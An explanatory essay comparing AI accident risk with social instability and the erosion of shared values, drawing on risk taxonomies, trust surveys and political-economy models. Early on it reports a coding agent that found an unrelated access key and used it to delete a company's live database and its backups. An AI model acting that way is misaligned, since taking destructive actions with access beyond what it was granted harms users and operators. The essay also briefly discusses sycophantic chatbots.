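# Social instability and the erosion of shared values as risks from AI, compared with the risk of accidents

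## What counts as an accident, social instability and a loss of shared values

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm when a system malfunctions or somebody abuses it. It can also do harm while working as its makers intended, by changing how people earn a living, follow the news, treat one another and settle disputes. Research on AI safety has mostly concerned malfunction and abuse. Since about 2019, some researchers, including political scientists, have argued that AI could also make whole societies less stable or erode shared values, and that this danger deserves as much concern as technical accidents. Assessing this argument requires clear definitions, because "accident", "instability" and "loss of values" refer to different kinds of things.

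A plain example of an accident occurred on 24 April 2026, when an AI agent, a program that can run commands as well as write text, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage, which turned out to hold the live data. The backups were stored close by and were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could find no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS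 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and harm to property and reputation.

The decline of trust among Americans is an example of a harm with no specific date. In 1972, 46% of American adults told the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that most people can be trusted. By 2018 the share was 34%, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in One Another* found the same share in 2023–24. Much of the fall happened without anyone changing their mind, because each generation has reached adulthood less trusting than the one before, and older, more trusting people have died. When Pew questioned the same group of about 4,000 people in 2020 and again in 2025, 14% had gained trust and 11% had lost it. Pew suggests half a dozen possible causes of the decline, including party polarisation, inequality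 and the internet, but does not settle on any of them. Trust has risen by around ten points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, even though people there use the internet too. Chatbots did not cause the American decline, which had levelled off before they reached the public.

The deletion happened at a specific time and through a specific sequence of steps. Its victims can be listed, and several people could have prevented it. The loss of trust is visible only as a trend, but twelve percentage points of American adults is about 30 million people, and their distrust arguably does more harm than a weekend's disruption at one company. It is unclear how to compare the two.

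### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when somebody forges a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) added the condition that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented the harm. It makes sense to extend this condition to users, since whoever left an access key within the agent's reach at PocketOS had a part in what followed. Accident risk is then the risk that an AI system causes unintended harm that its makers or users could in principle have foreseen or prevented. One source of it is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims other than those its makers or users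 intend.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that analysts who look only for accidents and misuse tend to trace a harm back only to its last step, the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. Their counter-example is the European railways of 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent but still disputed reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even defensively minded leaders towards war. Dafoe's later example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or firm for these, or to find a moment just before the harm when somebody could have intervened.

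Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions, with no single person or system at fault. A rough test is to change one participant and ask whether the harm would still happen. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than the skier who set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, uses a similar test to define structural harms as those that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work.) The paper also divides accidents into misalignment, where the system in some sense knew that it was acting against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where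 it did not. It leaves structural risks out of scope because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

Structural harm can happen quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell (2023) use it in *TASRA* as their example of harm for which no one in particular is responsible.

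### A cause on one side, an outcome on the other

"Accident" describes how a harm came about, while "social instability" and "value erosion" describe what the harm is. Asking which is worse is a bit like asking whether drunk driving kills more people than head injuries do, when many people die of head injuries caused by drunk driving.

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with and flatter its user, can be classified by its cause or by its outcome. Suppose a company wants a candid chatbot but trains it partly on users' approval, and the model ends up taking the user's side in every quarrel. The cause is an accident, since nobody wanted this behavior and more careful training could have prevented it. The outcome may be value erosion, if enough users become less inclined to admit a fault. The same outcome can also have different causes. A population can stop agreeing on basic facts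 because a foreign government floods it with propaganda, because chatbots make things up, or because media companies compete for attention in ways that none of them can give up alone without losing out to the others.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to put the field's terms in order, and now covers 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. It sorts each risk once by cause (whether a human or an AI system brought it about, on purpose or not, before or after release) and once by effect, in seven domains that range from discrimination to system failure. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions; the rest are mixed or unclear. The team found some entries too broad to code by cause, including "damage to political and economic institutions", which is close to what people mean by social instability but does not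 indicate a cause.

The nearest thing to an official scheme has the same seam running through it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

| Category | What the chapter covers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
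| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market, risks to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, their chapter on malicious use also covers sycophancy, unintended emotional dependence, and the erosion of public trust in information, which are related to manipulation but need not involve malice. Social instability has no chapter of its own, but this is weak evidence about how seriously the experts take the subject, because the 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor and focuses on risks at the frontier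 of AI capabilities.

### Two objections to the scheme

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.) He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident suggests that no one could have foreseen it and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain. He expects neither, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world but plenty of people will accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large benefit to themselves.

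Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partly melted down, assigned plenty of blame. These readers seem right about how the word is used, at least for industrial disasters. But their reply doesn't answer most of Krueger's complaint, because he mainly objected to using the two words as if they covered everything. A commenter on a related post set out the scale that lawyers use: harm someone intended, harm they knew would follow as a side effect, harm they knew might follow, harm they should have known might follow, and harm they could not have been expected to foresee. Only the last of these is an accident in law. Dafoe's definition is almost the opposite, because it requires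 that somebody could have foreseen the harm, so it includes negligence and recklessness.

A side effect that the developer knows about is still hard to classify. Critch and Russell put it in a separate category, "willful indifference", for companies that allow widespread harm as a by-product of seeking profit or influence. If the makers of the flattering chatbot discover the flattery and keep it because customers stay longer, the case changes from an accident to something like willful indifference, even though the model is the same.

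The other objection concerns the word "structural". Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk. The standard example is Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash was an accident that incentives helped cause. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explained his own disaster in much the same way. "This isn't a story about one bad agent," he wrote, as Live Science reported. He blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was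 making the connections safe.

If every risk has structural causes to some degree, no share of the total can be "structural", and Krueger's own opening claim that the large majority of AI existential risk is structural has no clear meaning. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), however, treats structural risk as a category with three kinds: structural causes, causes that lie in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between the two. Whittlestone and her co-author allow that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, provided one admits that its edges are vague. But with vague edges, one can't add up accident risk and structural risk separately and compare the totals, because the Uber crash would be counted in both.

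People can compare particular routes to harm, each with a starting point, a chain of steps and a result. In one, an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a line that needed repair, and a region loses power. In another, employers replace clerks with software, the clerks find no comparable work, and they stop believing that elections will help them. For both routes, one can ask how likely each step is, how many people suffer and how badly, whether the damage can be undone, and whether better engineering would have stopped it. The answers may still not yield a ranking, as Slattery and colleagues recorded neither likelihood nor severity for any of their 1,725 risks.

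### Signs of social instability

Social instability is a weakening of a society's ability to settle its conflicts without violence or institutional breakdown. Researchers can't observe that ability directly, so they rely on signs of it. One of the most widely used measures is the World Bank's political stability score for countries, which draws on ratings of armed conflict, orderly transfers of power, unrest, violent demonstrations, terrorism and ethnic tensions. QoG's *Political Stability and Absence of Violence/Terrorism, Estimate* defines the score as a measure of perceptions of how likely instability or political violence is. A country's score can therefore fall because observers have become more worried.

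Three signs matter most for arguments about AI: political violence, distrust of institutions, and hostility between parties. Political violence looks the easiest to count, but the measures conflict. In the United States, Kleinfeld (2026), in *Good News on Political Violence*, reported that threats against local officials spiked around the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, then fell to the lowest level since the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research project at Princeton, began collecting data. In a survey that followed about 7,500 people over four years, support for political violence fell on 51 of 53 indicators. Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026), published a month before Kleinfeld's piece, described a New York Times investigation in which officeholders said in dozens of interviews that threats were getting worse. Both accounts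 may be true. The newspaper pooled records from 2024 to August 2026 for every level of government up to Congress, while Kleinfeld's figures cover local officials and show the recent fall separately. Still, a writer could cite a respectable source to claim either that American politics was becoming more violent in 2026 or that it was becoming less so.

Distrust of institutions has a longer record. About 17% of Americans trust the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958, according to Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*. Distrust does not always indicate instability, since a public may rightly stop trusting a corrupt ministry. Political scientists use the term affective polarisation for hostility between parties, meaning dislike of the other side's supporters as people, beyond disagreement with their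 policies. Pew's surveys show it growing among both Republicans and Democrats over recent decades.

These signs do not always move together. Americans' trust in one another has been flat since 2018, while political violence rose and then, on Kleinfeld's figures, fell. Anyone who claims that AI destabilises societies therefore has to specify which sign they expect to change, and in which direction.

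### Shared values, and why slow harms might matter for catastrophe

Shared values are standards of conduct, such as honesty, keeping contracts and repaying loans, that most members of a society hold and expect one another to hold. People can lose that expectation while still following the standard. If everyone keeps repaying their debts but comes to believe that others will not, lenders will behave as though the standard no longer existed. The survey question about trust measures this expectation and gives little information about how people behave.

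Values change all the time, often for the better. Value erosion is the narrower case in which people lose a value through pressure or manipulation and would not endorse the loss on reflection. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Only privacy is clearly a standard of conduct; the other two are closer to features of a well-run economy, which shows how loosely writers in this field use the word "value".

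Unstable politics and weakened honesty are risk factors, meaning conditions that make a catastrophe more likely but would not end civilisation by themselves. Dafoe compares them to risk factors for cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. His example for AI is a democracy that handles the development of advanced AI badly because its citizens no longer share a foundation of agreed facts. The comparison with smoking makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Epidemiologists spent decades measuring how much smoking raises the risk of cancer, but no one has a comparable measurement of how much social instability raises the risk of a global catastrophe.

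## How AI could destabilise a society, in theory

A theory of how AI could destabilise a society has to explain who would act differently because of AI, and why. The main theories start from the loss of jobs, bargaining power or agreement about facts, or from how individual decisions to protest add up. Social scientists developed most of these ideas before chatbots existed, to explain revolutions, riots and the spread of voting rights.

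### Lost jobs and blocked careers

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when it improves many kinds of work and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. In a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe argues that AI belongs in this class and will probably have similar political effects. Such technologies make a society richer overall but take income and status from some groups. These losses are often hard to identify, so workers can't easily insure against them or bargain over them. People who only expect to lose may also resist, and Dafoe notes that the results have ranged from minor regulatory protections to revolutions. Unrest over AI could therefore begin before many people have lost their jobs to it.

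*What is Work For?* (2026) notes that mainstream social scientists often dismissed fears of technological unemployment as the "Luddite fallacy", arguing that inventions create more and better-paid jobs than they destroy in the long run. It also cites a large body of research in which digital technology divided workers sharply into winners and losers. Both can be true, because a clerk who loses her job at fifty gains little from the better jobs her grandchildren will have. In the meantime, she can express her discontent by voting.

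In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho doubts that displaced workers will fare as well in the long run as they did after earlier automation. Carvalho argues that earlier machines took over physical work, at which humans were never especially good, and displaced workers moved up to jobs that needed intelligence. AI takes over mental work, so there may be no higher-level jobs for them to move to.

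Lost work leads to instability only if people find nothing comparable and blame the government or the rich for it. Many people who lose a job blame themselves instead. The discontented also need somebody to organise them, and Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to modelling history, has a theory of where these organisers come from. His theory, which builds on the work of the political scientist Jack Goldstone, combines two pressures. Ordinary people grow poorer, and the society produces more people who expect elite positions than it has positions to offer. Turchin calls the second pressure "elite overproduction". Those who miss out on elite positions have the education and contacts to lead the discontented. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin links the first pressure to workers' loss of power. By his account, the Democrats were once the party of American workers but had by 2000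 become the party of the credentialed top tenth, while the Republicans mainly served the richest 1%.

AI could enlarge the surplus by reducing the number of openings, even if the number of graduates stayed the same. Suppose law schools turn out 1,200 graduates a year for 1,000 openings, leaving 200 without one. If software takes over a fifth of the work and openings fall to 800, that number doubles to 400. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2025) applied Turchin's theory to AI in this way and warned that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the whole country.

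In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk accepts an older version of the idea but denies that it describes the United States. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that educated people with blocked careers make dangerous opponents. Mounk objects that Turchin sometimes defines the elite by income and sometimes by rare posts such as elected office, and he argues that neither definition shows a new surplus. American graduates were doing well economically, since in about 2024 only around 5% of recent graduates were unemployed and underemployment was no more common than three decades earlier. There have always been too many would-be novelists and professors for the posts available, and most of those who fail find decent work elsewhere. Mounk also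 says that the voters behind the recent political upheaval are mostly working-class. He checked Turchin's own count of riots and similar events in four northern states and found that it peaked around 1825 to 1835, decades before the rise in instability that the theory requires.

Mounk's objections to the definitions and the data hold regardless of AI's effects. His argument about jobs is less secure, because it describes a labour market that AI had barely affected. The fallback careers he suggests for failed writers and academics, such as advertising and university administration, consist largely of mental work that AI is becoming able to do. If those careers shrink too, the United States would start to resemble Huntington's South Korea, where Mounk agrees that the mechanism worked. The evidence so far is mixed on whether young people are losing such jobs to AI.

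### Lost bargaining power

Governments pay attention to discontented people partly because those people can do damage. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give poorer people the vote, even though they were likely to use it to tax the elites. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, and inequality, which had been climbing, fell.

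In a simplified version of their idea, an elite concedes when

chance of a successful revolt × cost of the revolt > cost of conceding.

In an invented example, an elite would lose 100 in a successful revolt, and would give up 10 to provide the schools, pensions and votes that would prevent one. If a revolt has a 0.3 chance of success, the elite's expected loss is 30, so it is better off conceding. Suppose the government then automates its policing. Cameras recognise faces, software identifies the organisers, and machines replace conscripts, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. The chance of success falls to 0.05 and the expected loss to 5. That is less than the elite gives up in concessions, so it stops making them. Automating the economy could have the same effect. If the chance of success stayed at 0.3 but strikers could no longer halt production, so that the elite would lose only 30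 in a successful revolt, the expected loss would be 9, which is also less than 10.

In the original model, by contrast, an attempted revolution always succeeds, but the share of the country's wealth it would destroy varies from year to year. The poor stay quiet unless a revolution would leave enough wealth to tempt them, and then the elite has to respond. It can pay them off, but everyone knows that the payments will stop once the threat passes. If such threats are rare, the poor reject this temporary offer and the elite has to give them the vote, which lasts, but if threats are frequent, the poor can believe the promise of payments because the elite will soon face another threat. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

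By this reasoning, if AI automation made promising moments for revolt rarer but didn't eliminate them, it would push the elite towards lasting concessions when one did arrive. The elite would stop making concessions altogether only if revolt became unattractive even at the most promising moments.

Ending concessions need not cause unrest, since people who can't win may not protest. Carvalho cites research in which Chinese local governments responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, which quelled unrest. He also expects AI-made virtual worlds to distract people who might otherwise have protested. In a separate paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that small concessions can look like weakness and invite larger demands, so an elite may have to choose between repression and full democracy. Cheap automated policing makes repression the easier choice. A country that did this might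 well get a better World Bank score for political stability, since observers would see less unrest, even though it had become worse at settling conflicts because one side could no longer raise them.

The historical evidence for the bargain is mixed. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites a study by Aidt and Jensen in which extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 were correlated with signs of revolutionary threat. Its model case is Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. But Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined all the democratisations since 1800 and found that deliberate choice by rulers could help explain at most about a third of them. Fear of revolution is only one of several motives within that third. South Africa fits the bargain, according to an essay in the magazine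 Asterisk that is also called *Democracy by Mistake*, because fear of unrest helped persuade President F. W. de Klerk to give up apartheid. In more than two-thirds of cases, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered. If Treisman is right, AI may matter less by changing what rulers want than by helping them avoid mistakes, which would also be bad for democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that an elite can't take back the vote once it has granted it, which further limits how well the model applies to present-day democracies. They were explaining how people gained power, so anyone who uses the model to predict that people will lose it has to add an account of how that would happen.

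*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a future government living off AI revenue with governments that live off oil and so have little need of their citizens' work. The comparison is part of a wider argument about "gradual disempowerment". The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies, but their citizens have little say in government. The comparison therefore suggests that losing economic leverage endangers political rights more reliably than living standards.

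### Carvalho's three amplifiers

Carvalho extends the concession argument by asking what could turn a loss of bargaining power into a catastrophe. He describes three "amplifiers", processes that would greatly magnify the effects of AI, and presents the result as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

Economic concentration comes first. Governments that badly need growth and fear China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data. With state backing and cheap capital, the companies buy up suppliers and customers. Other firms dismiss their staff and rebuild themselves around AI, and then can't easily stop using it when the price goes up. Eventually the AI companies can punish a hostile firm or a foreign country by cutting off its access, which Carvalho compares to calling a national strike. This requires the leading developers to stay well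 ahead of lower-cost rivals. Carvalho thought this less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable and inexpensive open model, in January 2025, though he expected that companies selling AI applications might still gain a good deal of power.

His next amplifier, the breaking of democratic and egalitarian institutions, would operate even in a competitive market. The rich have always depended on other people's work. Even a feudal lord who treated his peasants harshly needed his steward and blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which clean the house and grow food. The family no longer sells anything, so the state has no transactions to tax, just when millions of unemployed people need its help. Nobody with power has a material reason to support a universal basic income, and the rich feel little sympathy because they now rarely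 meet anyone who isn't rich.

This treats the elite as a single group with a single interest, but historically it has often been divided. One of the rival explanations Acemoglu and Robinson discuss is that factions within the elite extended the vote to gain support against each other. They consider this less important than the threat of revolution but accept that it probably contributed. As long as elections decide who governs, politicians who need votes will go on courting voters who have no jobs.

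The last amplifier is a collapse of human productivity. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of participants in coding contests, while its predecessor had performed at about the median. Carvalho imagines a school pupil who reads this and decides not to learn to code. If enough pupils do the same, the program might outperform 95% of the next cohort without having improved. Firms would then adopt it more widely, and even fewer people would learn to code. He adds that the decline could speed up because practice at one skill helps with others, people pick up skills from their peers, and neighbourhoods without work lose the role models who teach diligence and punctuality.

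Carvalho's closest precedent is the collapse of indigenous societies under colonialism, but colonial governments confiscated land and took children away, and a discouraging news story is a much weaker force. He also cites considerable evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and software. For the collapse he describes to happen, discouragement would have to outweigh this help across most of the economy, and he doesn't estimate either. Even then, the collapse would contribute to unrest only indirectly, by making people easier to replace, which would weaken their bargaining position again.

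### Lost agreement about facts

People who want to settle a dispute peacefully usually need to agree roughly on what happened, such as who won an election or whether the police fired first. Cheap AI-made images, voices and videos can make this harder because people may believe a fake or disbelieve something genuine. Disbelief helps anyone embarrassed by genuine evidence, who can call it fake without having to forge anything. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

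If forgery becomes easy, people could have good reason to doubt genuine evidence. Suppose that in one year 20 genuine recordings of politicians taking bribes come out, along with one skilful forgery. A voter who can't tell them apart should be about 95% confident in any one recording, since 20 of the 21 are real. If 60 forgeries circulate with the same 20 genuine recordings, the voter should be only 25% confident. The claim that a recording is fake, which used to be almost always false, is now true three times out of four, even though the voter is no more gullible and the politicians are no more corrupt. A politician's supporters have good reason to accept that claim, his opponents don't want to, and an honest politician who has been framed is no more likely to be believed than a corrupt one.

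The calculation assumes that voters have only the recording to go on. People have always been able to invent written quotations, and readers cope by checking who published them. They could learn to treat video the same way, and easily made fakes might then make reputable publishers more valuable. That works as long as people on both sides trust some of the same publishers. Carvalho observes that mainstream media and expert bodies had lost credibility with large parts of the public before AI was widely used, and Dafoe made a similar point about social media in 2020, qualified with "arguably". If each party trusts only its own outlets, people who check the source will still disagree. But in that case much of the damage came before the fakes, and it is hard to say how much AI adds.

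A government can also divide people without forging anything. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies but is unsure which policy it will want next. Changing people's minds costs money, and when the public is evenly divided, the elite only has to persuade a few people to change the majority. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite therefore moves faster towards division. This can reverse when two elites alternate in power, because a divided public is also easy for the rival to win over, so the one in office may prefer to build cohesion. On this account, the danger is greater under a single entrenched elite than in a democracy with real competition. The model assumes that spending on persuasion works, which needs to be tested by experiment.

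### Small changes and large riots

Grievances alone don't turn into riots. Most people who might join a riot first look at how many others have joined, because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) builds a theory on this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins.

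In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold has only moved from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

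The general rule is short. Let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*,

and the riot stops growing when *F(r) = r*. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread around that average, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. The average willingness to riot had not changed.

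AI could affect people's thresholds for joining a riot or what they see others doing. Layoffs might lower some people's thresholds, facial recognition might raise others', and a social media feed that shows everyone the first broken window could merge many small crowds into one large one. If Granovetter is right, a forecaster who knows the average effect of these changes still can't say whether a given crowd will riot. Whether it riots also doesn't show how angry most of its members are. Chance matters a great deal too. In Granovetter's example of a city with evenly spread thresholds, where crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% stop at one rioter. Two similar cities could therefore adopt the same AI systems and have very different amounts of unrest.

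Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with thresholds averaging 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot fizzled out in the rest. When people sometimes joined too early or hung back, with an average error rate of about 3%, the riots spread to practically everyone within 25 steps, because someone always acted out of turn and bridged the gap in thresholds. The effect was stronger in crowds of 1,000 and much weaker in groups of ten. So the average threshold does matter for large crowds that are already fairly willing to riot, and surveys can provide useful information about it. Crowds less willing to riot became harder to predict, because a person acting on impulse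 could now start a riot that exact thresholds would have ruled out.

Both papers study artificial crowds, and Granovetter did not test his model on real riots. Still, they suggest that someone who knew AI was multiplying street incidents could reasonably predict more riots across a country, but could do little better than guess the town or the month. For example, if each incident has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, and a city with ten incidents still has a 35% chance.

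### How AI could steady a society

By the same theories, AI might also make societies more stable, most obviously through growth. Carvalho argues that rich countries have promised pensions and healthcare they can't afford with slow productivity growth and fewer workers. The US Treasury puts the federal government's unfunded obligations at $79.5 trillion over 75 years. If AI produced enough growth to pay for these promises, it would remove a large source of future conflict. According to Dafoe, economists overwhelmingly believe that AI will create enough benefits to make everyone better off.

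Everyone ends up better off only if the losers are compensated, and markets don't do that automatically. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why inequality rises by default when income shifts from work to ownership. Each person has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, but a small number of people own most of the capital and even more of the AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares ways to share the gains so that nobody loses, using taxes on workers, monopoly profits, or both.

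Better public services could help as well. A benefits office that answers the same day, or a tutor for every child who has fallen behind, would give people some reason to trust the state. People would also need a person to appeal to when the system gets a case wrong. Researchers have begun to test AI mediators, which might help opponents find wording that both can accept, if both sides believe the mediator is neutral. They will be hardest to convince of this where people already disagree about basic facts.

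Carvalho wants competition policy to limit economic control as well as protect consumers, some legislators to be chosen by lot, and countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems. He wants governments to start before the new interests become entrenched, and *Position* urges them to pass its tax early for much the same reason. The concession model also supports acting early. In it, the poor turn down a promise of future payments when they expect the elite to stop fearing them, and they accept the vote because the elite can't withdraw it. If AI weakens ordinary people's bargaining power, they will get better terms while they still have some of that power, and they will need terms that are hard to reverse.

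## How AI could erode shared values, in theory

Theories of instability mostly take people's values as given and address when people will protest, riot or submit. AI might also change those values. Value erosion is a loss of values, through pressure or manipulation, that people would not endorse on reflection. Its near opposite is value lock-in, where a set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it. Efforts to prevent erosion can lead to lock-in, since the surest way to stop a value from eroding is to make it impossible to change.

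### Telling erosion from change

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had insulted him. Duelling was illegal and many people thought it immoral, but neither man faced legal consequences and Wellington's career was secure, according to Inside Story. A few decades later duelling had almost disappeared. In *In Defence of Honour*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against it were already old. Lawyers, clergy and moralists had condemned it, and Enlightenment thinkers had called it irrational because the winner need not be in the right. Appiah thinks duelling ended when it lost its prestige. He credits the "increasing vulgarity of the duel" with finally making its wickedness obvious, as quoted in Barnes & Noble's *The Honor Code*. A critic in The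 New York Review of Books replied that he underrates argument, and that social changes gave the traditional moral case new force.

On either account, ridicule helped end the gentleman's code, and ridicule is a kind of pressure, so its decline meets the first half of the definition of erosion. It doesn't meet the second half, because hardly anyone who thinks about the code today wants it back.

Privacy is a harder case because it is less clear whether people endorse its loss. People are under pressure to give it up, since companies that gather more data can sell better advertising, and a person who refuses to hand any over will struggle to bank, travel or keep up with friends. Dafoe notes that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance that the public had never properly debated, and that Congress then passed laws to clarify the rules. This suggests that people had not accepted at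 least part of the loss. But many people still trade their data for free services, years after learning how the trade works, and some of them surely think it is fair. The decline of privacy looks like erosion where people didn't know about it or had no alternative, and otherwise like ordinary change.

The test also depends on who does the reflecting, and when. Wellington felt he had to fight his duel, while his great-grandchildren would have found the idea absurd, but their opinion had been shaped in part by the very change being judged. A commenter on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* adds that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. The commenter also argues that once people live closely with AI systems, it will become ever harder to work out what they would have valued otherwise. Wei Dai is a computer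 engineer known, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, for his work in cryptography and AI safety. He thinks there is no agreed account of the right way to reflect on values. He also sees morality as largely a status game, in which case people asked to reflect may give whichever answer earns approval. Endorsement on reflection therefore settles easy cases like duelling better than hard ones. For hard cases, it may be more useful to find out whether people knew what was happening, could refuse, and can still go back.

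### Two doubts about shared values

The shared values that matter most here are few and modest, so even a diverse modern society can have them and lose them. People who will never agree about abortion or God can still expect each other to repay loans, tell the truth in court and leave office after losing an election.

People sometimes turn out to agree less than they seemed to. Dafoe's example is the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. Later research showed that when the groups' actual crime rates differ, an imperfect predictor can't simultaneously have equal rates of false alarms, equal rates of missed offenders and scores that mean the same risk for everyone. People who had all wanted the courts to be fair discovered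 that they wanted different things. The new technology exposed a disagreement that already existed, but someone reading a survey could easily mistake this for the loss of a shared value.

The other doubt is that moral progress has often looked like decay to people living through it. A defender of duelling in 1829 could have complained that gentlemen were turning into cowards. If engineers of the time had built machines that upheld the values of the British upper class, those machines would have upheld duelling. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) warns for a similar reason that fixed objectives could lock present-day limitations into more capable systems, and recommends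 treating ethical principles as uncertain and open to revision. Anyone who warns of erosion therefore has to show how the value is being lost, because older people's dislike of the result proves very little.

### Values that cost too much to keep

A company racing to release an AI system may skimp on safety tests because they take time. In 2020 Dafoe pointed out that the same reasoning applies to any human value. If keeping a value hurts performance, and a lot depends on winning, competitors have a reason to give it up. The mere mention of a rival can create this pressure. For example, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

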